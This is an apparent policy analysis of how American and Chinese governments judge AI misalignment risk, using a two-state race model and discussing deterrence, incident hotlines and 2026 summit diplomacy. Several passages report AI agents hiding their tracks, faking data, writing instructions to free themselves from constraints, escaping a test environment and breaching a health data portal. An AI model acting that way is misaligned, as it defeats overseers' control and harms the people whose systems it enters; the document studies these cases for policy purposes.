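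This plausibly explains Trump's talk of a "hoax", but it is hard to test because a leader who privately believed in the danger would have the same reason to deny it. The explanation also depends on the assumption that admitting the danger weakens the case for racing, which isn't always true. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Vance both acknowledged the danger without giving up on the race, and a government that can do the same has less need to deny it.

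Company leaders had strong motives for doubt too, since their fortunes depended on building AI. Many of them still believed in the danger, or at least said they did. So a motive to doubt can't be enough by itself to produce disbelief, though it may have more effect on someone who has never studied the subject. Altman, for example, had written about misalignment before he had an AI company to defend, whereas a president may first hear of it after promising to win the AI race.

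A country may also keep developing a technology after its original reason for doing so has disappeared. Ellsberg says the American scientists set aside almost every moral objection because they feared a German bomb. But after Germany surrendered in 1945, the government pressed them to work harder. If AI followed the same pattern, officials might keep doubting the danger even after the rival that gave them a motive to doubt it had fallen behind.

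### Whether security officials will see the danger first

Some people expect security officials to take AGI seriously before politicians do, and no later than the AI labs. According to one version of this argument, posted on an online forum in early 2025, governments want control of any technology that could change the balance of power, as they did with nuclear weapons, and AGI could change it more than any earlier invention. Security thinkers should take AGI seriously first because they pay closer attention to the balance of power than elected officials do and look further ahead.

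Even if this is right, it shows only that security officials will notice AGI's power. In the same forum argument, persuading a government that AGI is powerful is a separate task from persuading it that a misaligned AGI is dangerous. An official who has grasped only the first point will want his country to build AGI sooner. To see the second, he also has to ask whether his country could control it. The nuclear precedent isn't very encouraging, since the United States had nuclear weapons for well over a decade before it began fitting them with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use.

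Planners who spend their careers preparing for a nuclear war that has never happened are unlikely to dismiss a danger just because it is improbable or unprecedented. The American survey gives this some support, but no similar survey of politicians exists.

Several politicians had raised the issue before the survey began. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, collects statements made by American politicians from both parties in the summer of 2025. One said that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Another called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats and asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its own systems. The page includes these statements because they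 support its case, so they don't show what most politicians thought, but they make it hard to claim that security officials noticed the danger first.

The same page offers a simpler explanation for the whole gap between governments and labs, which is that few people understand the threat yet. If so, perceptions should converge as officials learn more, whatever their country's position in the race. The idea has spread through Chinese agencies since 2024, which fits this explanation, but Trump's repeated dismissals fit it less well unless nobody has explained the danger to him.

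Authoritarian governments should arguably also be especially afraid of misaligned AI, because they try to prevent any centre of power they can't command. The closest historical parallel is again from the war, when Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled, in a passage quoted by Nautilus, that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule. So Hitler had heard of a danger that American presidents apparently hadn't. But he also joked about it, and the German project faltered because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, not because he was afraid of it.

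Authoritarian rule can also hide the danger from the people in charge. An engineer who discovers that a national champion's new model deceives its operators may be afraid to report it. Leaders who see AI mainly as a way to watch and persuade citizens may be satisfied with a system that says the right things. A regime that wants control has reason to fear misalignment, but only if someone tells it the truth about its own systems.

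### Britain's early warning

Britain named misalignment as a danger before most governments did. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the changes it could bring to the country and the world. The strategy appeared more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and its term "non-aligned" is more specific than "loss of control".

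In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the AI Safety Institute, where government researchers test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasised the misuse of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But officials evidently remained interested in misalignment. Later that year the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, and McCallum spoke about AI systems that might evade control.

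Britain may have found the danger easier to admit because it wasn't leading the race. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google, so British ministers had no leading company of their own to slow down. They also hadn't promised voters that they would beat China to AGI, so they could repeat researchers' warnings without undermining a national policy.

China is also behind, but its position is different because it is trying to catch up. A state in that position may fear that admitting the danger will help the leading state hold it back. If having less to lose makes it easier to be candid about the danger, that should apply mainly to states that aren't trying to win the race.

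Other explanations fit Britain's record just as well. The country had unusual expertise, including DeepMind's founders and the Oxford institute where Armstrong and colleagues wrote their model of the race. Ministers may also have seen AI safety as a way for a medium-sized country to gain influence over a technology that American companies dominated. A single sentence in a long strategy may show only that one well-informed official helped to draft it.

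Comparing Britain with other countries that are not leading in AI would help to separate these explanations. France, for example, called the summit it hosted in Paris in 2025 the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment and opportunity. France had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote, so this could mean that even a modest stake in the race discourages candour, or that Britain's expertise mattered more than its position. A better test would be a country with no AI company to protect and no group of AI safety researchers nearby. If its government also warned about misalignment without prompting, that would be good evidence that governments with less to lose find it easier to admit the danger.

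## What differing perceptions mean for agreements and strategy

If two states both fear misaligned AI, each mainly needs to know that the other will hold back. If only one is afraid, that assurance won't help, because the other doesn't want to hold back. A simple two-state example shows the difference and helps in judging the strategies that governments and companies have proposed.

### A two-state example

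Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, not estimates for real countries.

| Choices | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A races, B holds back | 1 − p | 0.2(1 − p) |
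| A holds back, B races | 0.2(1 − p) | 1 − p |
| Both race | 0.5(1 − p) | 0.5(1 − p) |

If both states hold back, each gets only 0.6, because it gives up the chance to dominate and waits longer for AI's benefits. If both race, each expects half the value of a safe victory, because either might win and both bear the expense.

If a state expects its rival to hold back, its expected payoff is 0.6 from holding back and 1 − p from racing, so it will hold back only if it thinks p, the chance of disaster, is above 0.4. If it expects its rival to race, its expected payoff is 0.2(1 − p) from holding back and 0.5(1 − p) from racing, so racing is better unless disaster is certain. The rival's racing already exposes it to the danger, so holding back would only reduce its share of the prize.

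Now suppose that A thinks the risk is 50% and B thinks it is 10%. If A holds back, B expects 0.9 from racing and 0.6 from holding back. If A races, B expects 0.45 from racing and 0.18 from holding back. B therefore races whatever A does. A anticipates this and races too, because it then expects 0.25 from racing and only 0.1 from holding back. If the true risk is 50%, B's mistake leaves each state with 0.25 instead of 0.6.

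Teaching B a little about the danger wouldn't change this. B holds back only when it thinks the risk is above 40%, so it would behave the same way if it thought the risk was 35%.

Even if both states think the risk is 50%, they may still race, because each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. At exactly 60%, racing and holding back are each worth 0.4 to it. The more dangerous the states think racing is, the less trust they need. If both put the risk at 70%, each needs to be only about 23% confident that the other will hold back.

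Each state's choice therefore depends on what it believes about the other's beliefs. Suppose A fears the danger but thinks there is only an even chance that B does. An unworried B would race, so A thinks B is at most 50% likely to hold back, and A races, even if B is in fact just as frightened. Or suppose A thinks B is 70% likely to fear the danger, and that a frightened B would be 80% likely to trust A enough to hold back. The chance that B holds back is then only 56%, and A still races. A government that privately believes in the danger but calls it a fantasy in public therefore gives a frightened rival a reason to race.

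Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, described a similar difficulty in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but both have also stressed AI's value in competition, which makes it hard for them to act together. In the example, the states always share that interest, but they show restraint only when both see the danger and trust each other.

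Inspections would help two states that both fear misalignment, because each could check that the other was holding back. They wouldn't change the choice of a B that sees a 10% risk, since it prefers to race even when it is certain that A won't. The Los Angeles Times reports that senior American officials doubt anyone could credibly verify or enforce an AI agreement with China. If they are right, even two governments that both fear misalignment could fail to agree.

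The example leaves out that real states can choose how hard to race, change their minds and punish each other later. It also assumes the danger is the same whoever races, which matters a great deal for the argument that the careful side should try to win.

### Staying ahead of a careless rival

Anthropic's Sarah Heck argued for an American lead in September, saying "You cannot do safety from second place." If a careless state builds superintelligence first, a careful state's precautions won't protect anyone from that system. On this view, a state that fears misalignment should race because its rival does not share that fear.

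The two-state example supports only part of this. In it, A should race if B is certain to, but racing gets A a larger share of an equally dangerous future. Heck's claim requires A's victory to be safer than B's. Suppose a win by A carries a 20% risk of disaster, a win by B carries a 50% risk, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 35%. If better chips raise A's chance of winning to 80%, the overall risk falls to 26%, so Heck's claim holds in this case.

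But suppose A raises its chance of winning to 80% by cutting its testing, and this raises the risk from its own project from 20% to 35%. The overall risk is then 38%, which is higher than if A had stayed careful and accepted an even race. With these numbers, cutting testing increases the overall risk if A's own risk rises above about 31%.

The argument therefore assumes that the leader is careful and will stay careful while it hurries, which the American record gives some reason to doubt. The Los Angeles Times reports that on the day Heck spoke, OpenAI disclosed six new cases of its agents hiding their tracks, faking data or writing instructions to free themselves from constraints. It also reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken out in July until their victim told the company. Even if Anthropic is careful, Heck was talking about the United States, whose lead belongs equally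 to OpenAI and to a Pentagon that considers slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

A lead gives a careful state room to take precautions, as in the race model. It may also make governments more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. Chan also told the Los Angeles Times that China seems more open to an agreement as it falls behind. But at a panel reported by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks.

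Either government could make Heck's argument sincerely, since each sees the danger mainly in the other's AI. If each concludes that only its own victory would be safe, both will race, and at least one will be wrong about which side is careful.

A state can also protect its lead by slowing its rival, without cutting its own precautions. On 16 November the American Commerce Department restricted China's ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the dispute. Such restrictions can increase the lead, but they can also increase the enmity that makes a race dangerous. They also make warnings about safety sound like an excuse. At the United Nations Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that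 safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets the remark as aimed at American chip controls.

### Telling the rival about the danger

If B races because it underestimates the risk, A could try to correct the mistake by sharing incident reports, safety test results, or methods for aligning AI. Each would affect B differently.

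Incidents are harder to dismiss when someone outside the rivalry confirms them. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chinese officials may not regard an American ally as neutral, but Australia had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed an American company. China's Ministry of State Security could read about the escape of OpenAI's agents, so it did not need Americans to explain the case before describing how it happened.

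Test results are easier to doubt. A Chinese regulator has accused an unnamed country of inventing results to discredit foreign models. State A could avoid this problem by sharing the tests themselves. If B's own engineers ran them on a Chinese model and watched it deceive its operators, B's leaders wouldn't have to rely on Washington's claims. They would also learn that the danger exists in their own laboratories, which an American incident can't prove.

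Better alignment methods could help even if B's leaders never changed their minds about the risk. In the extended race model, the leader took no precautions when it saw only 10% of the risk. If better methods cut the sacrifice required for full safety from a fifth of the value of winning to a twentieth, a leader with the same beliefs would take every precaution its lead allowed.

Sharing alignment methods can backfire when states are already holding back. Suppose both states in the example put the risk at 50%, trust each other and hold back, so each gets a payoff of 0.6. If a new method then lowers the true risk to 30% and both states know it, each would rather race, and each ends up with 0.35. They are worse off even though the technology is safer, because fear had restrained them. If they were already racing, the same method would raise each state's payoff from 0.25 to 0.35. The United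 States and China are much closer to racing than to holding back, which favours sharing.

Warning states about the dangers of AI may also make them want it more. An official who hears that a machine might overpower humanity may conclude that his country needs one. Suppose a briefing raises B's estimate of the risk from 10% to 50%, but also raises the value B places on winning alone from 1 to 1.3. Racing against an A that holds back is then worth 0.65 to B, which is still more than the 0.6 it gets from holding back, so B races despite the warning. B would prefer to hold back only if it put the risk above about 54%.

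This was probably a better reason for silence in 2015 than it is now. Trump and Chen Yixin, China's security minister, already know that the technology is valuable. Warnings about superintelligence in particular may still alert Chinese leaders to its value, if they are as sceptical about it as Jake Sullivan believes.

Sharing evidence of danger can also reveal capability. If a report describes an agent breaking out of a locked environment, readers learn how well the agent can hack. Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous, so it would be safer for states to describe how a model's training went wrong without publishing its scores, though the same test often measures both danger and capability.

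A rival also has reason to suspect that safety talks are a way to spy on it. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, supports the talks partly because they show Washington where China is going with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would be less willing to admit that a model had escaped.

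Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long an incident channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. He also pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could share them with each other.

### Limits the rival would accept for its own reasons

A state that can't persuade its rival to worry about misalignment might still get a useful agreement by appealing to a danger the rival already fears. At the Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and later a global system for raising the alarm. The Straits Times lists hacking, biological weapons,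 runaway agents and military AI among the dangers that concern both Washington and Beijing.

An agreement aimed at other risks helps with misalignment to the extent that it requires the same precautions. A rule confining hacking agents to isolated laboratory networks could appeal to a Chinese official who fears American cyberattacks, and it would also help contain an agent that tried to escape. A ban on helping terrorists make pathogens would help much less with misalignment. A company could comply by training its model to refuse certain questions and by vetting its customers, but the model might still be pursuing an aim of its own.

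In the example, suppose that both states race but agree to isolate their agents, and that this cuts the true risk from 50% to 40%. Each state's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30, even though B still thinks the danger is small and neither state has slowed down. That is half of what each would get if both held back, but it doesn't require either state to change its mind.

The weakness is that each state would interpret the rules according to its own fear. A government that isolates AI agents because it fears enemy hackers may stop once it believes its defences are good enough, or exempt its own military laboratories because it trusts the people there. A government worried about misalignment would consider those laboratories among the most important places to isolate agents. Because the two never agreed on the purpose of the agreement, they could argue for years about whether someone had broken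 it.

Amodei's order of steps suggests that inspections set up for one purpose might later serve another. Inspectors who begin by checking that a company won't help make a pathogen could later check whether its models conceal their aims. They would need permission for the new checks, and a state that had accepted inspections only for biological weapons could reasonably refuse.

### What deterrence requires states to believe

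In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that seems to avoid the problem of persuasion. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could ultimately bomb the state's data centres. Because each state can threaten to do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

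In the example, B, which sees a 10% risk, gains 0.3 by racing if A holds back and 0.27 if A races too. If B expects to lose more than 0.3 to sabotage, it will hold back in both cases, even though it still thinks the danger of misalignment is small. A, which sees a 50% risk, can then hold back as well.

For deterrence to work, B must believe that A would discover its project, would be willing to attack it, and could do enough damage. If B thinks there is only an even chance of all this, the damage has to exceed 0.6 to have the same effect. A must believe that B's project threatens it, but fear of domination is enough, so deterrence could work even if neither state had heard of misalignment.

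It does require them to believe that AI could be decisive. If Chinese leaders doubted that superintelligence was coming, they would have little reason to risk a war by attacking an American project, and American leaders who knew of these doubts would have little reason to fear an attack. The states could also disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. A training run that looks routine to the country conducting it might look like one to a rival that expects much more from the next model.

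A state that fears only domination would also threaten the wrong projects. It might ignore a careless laboratory too small to dominate anyone but still able to release an agent that nobody can contain. It would also have no reason to stop its own projects, so deterrence can't replace the leading country's awareness of misalignment risk.

Runaway agents may pose the greatest difficulty, because under this strategy every state expects cyberattacks on its AI facilities. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and got into a Chinese data centre, it could look as if Washington had begun its sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warned in November that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A government aware of misalignment risk would at least consider that the agent had acted on its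 own, while one unaware of it might find the idea ridiculous. Even a government that considered this explanation might doubt it, because a real saboteur would also blame a runaway agent.

### From the Beijing summit to an incident channel

American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026 is a test of these ideas, because the two governments agreed on several things while showing few signs that they judged misalignment the same way.

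When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, two years after the disappointing meeting in Geneva. Chow reports that by July the governments had announced few details. The agreement didn't single out a danger, and alarm about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill alone could have prompted the talks.

Progress was slow. A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a dialogue meeting before the visit appeared "entirely unlikely". But Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before the summit, and China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected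 national security. Meanwhile, Trump was assuring the public that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Roytburg takes this contrast as an early sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy didn't fully match.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the summit's two agreements: a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. He adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was similar, except that it called the technology AI.

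The planned hotline's purpose was closer to misalignment than anything the two governments had agreed on before. Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported that it was meant to help the countries reach a common view of major risks such as runaway agents. Experts who spoke to VOA named different events that it might cover. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included both deliberate attacks using AI and unexpected behaviour during research.

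These choices would determine what the two states learned about each other's view of the danger. Under Chan's threshold, neither state would have to report an AI agent that escaped and hid its tracks but caused no damage, even though such a warning might change an official's estimate of the risk. Under Triolo's, they would exchange such reports often. A channel that covered only deliberate attacks would address misuse but not misalignment.

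The channel can help contain an incident and prevent a war over it, but it operates after something has gone wrong. It doesn't require a laboratory to spend longer testing a model. A state that thinks the risk is 10% loses almost nothing by accepting the channel, so the agreement is weak evidence that either government takes misalignment seriously. It is most likely to affect the race indirectly, through what readers learn from the reports.

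Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, made a similar point after the summit. In a post carried by Wallstreetcn as *What Will the November US-China AI Dialogue Discuss?*, it argued that without a system for reporting incidents, the countries couldn't build a record of cases, and without one they wouldn't understand how the risks were developing. It wanted rules on what each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if a side failed to report.

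According to the same post, the November dialogue should first settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. This would be a useful place to begin, because if one delegation meant a leaked password and the other meant a system that resists being switched off, they would find out before writing rules that depended on the difference. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal was simply a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

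### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, but warned against illusions about how different the countries' interests were.

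Testing before release is more promising than a hotline, because it could reveal a misaligned model before anyone uses it. But the speech didn't commit the governments to testing for misalignment. American officials had chosen to identify the most important models by their hacking ability, and Chinese reviewers might think first of forbidden political content. The two sides could have a productive exchange about both without discussing whether a model had learned the wrong aim. Testing would also need safeguards, because some of OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

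Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel agreed in September was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department introduced its new chip restrictions, so Chinese officials preparing to hear American advice on safety were also dealing with an American attempt to slow them down.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says that Xi asked the countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His request could cover misalignment, though it doesn't name it. When Trump announced his "joint guardrails" the next day, he said that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". The technology's own power seemed to worry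 him, which is closer to a fear of losing control than his usual remarks about China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of the guardrails or said when the countries would negotiate them. It also mentions that a series of technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace his cyber director, so he may have been thinking about the outages.

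Bessent was more definite that day about the agreement to keep people involved in major military operations. He told CNBC that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence for this understanding is mostly Bessent's word. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death*, a Czech news article, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. The article compares the understanding with the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to people. Extending that principle to ordinary military operations would be a considerable step if China confirmed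 that it had agreed to do so.

The governments also haven't said what would count as human involvement. It could mean a general approving a week of strikes in advance, or an officer confirming every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they would have to decide which operations are major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be hard to check because, from outside, a missile launch looks much the same whether a person made the decision or pressed a button when a computer prompted it.

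The understanding addresses the danger of machines starting or escalating a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A misaligned system that only gives advice could therefore do a lot of harm even with a commander still involved. The rule would help most where people had the time and information to question the machine's advice.

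The understanding is a good example of a limit that both states can accept for their own reasons, but it does nothing to slow the laboratories. Bessent presented this as a virtue, and it probably made agreement easier to reach.

The harder questions were left for officials. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the next dialogue session for the 27th, apparently meaning 27 November, and were preparing it as part of their trade negotiations. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what it produced. Handling AI safety alongside tariffs gives the talks senior leaders and regular meetings. It could also tempt each side to trade a safety measure for a tariff cut or a chip licence, which would make it harder to tell whether either wanted the measure for its own sake.

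Three days before the planned session, Gilad Abiri argued in a commentary for the Chinese business publication Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. None of the steps agreed by then required developers to do anything before release. A shared requirement could make laboratories in both countries spend longer on the same checks. That would give a government that wanted to be careful but feared falling behind a reason to accept it, though a government that saw little danger would need a different incentive.
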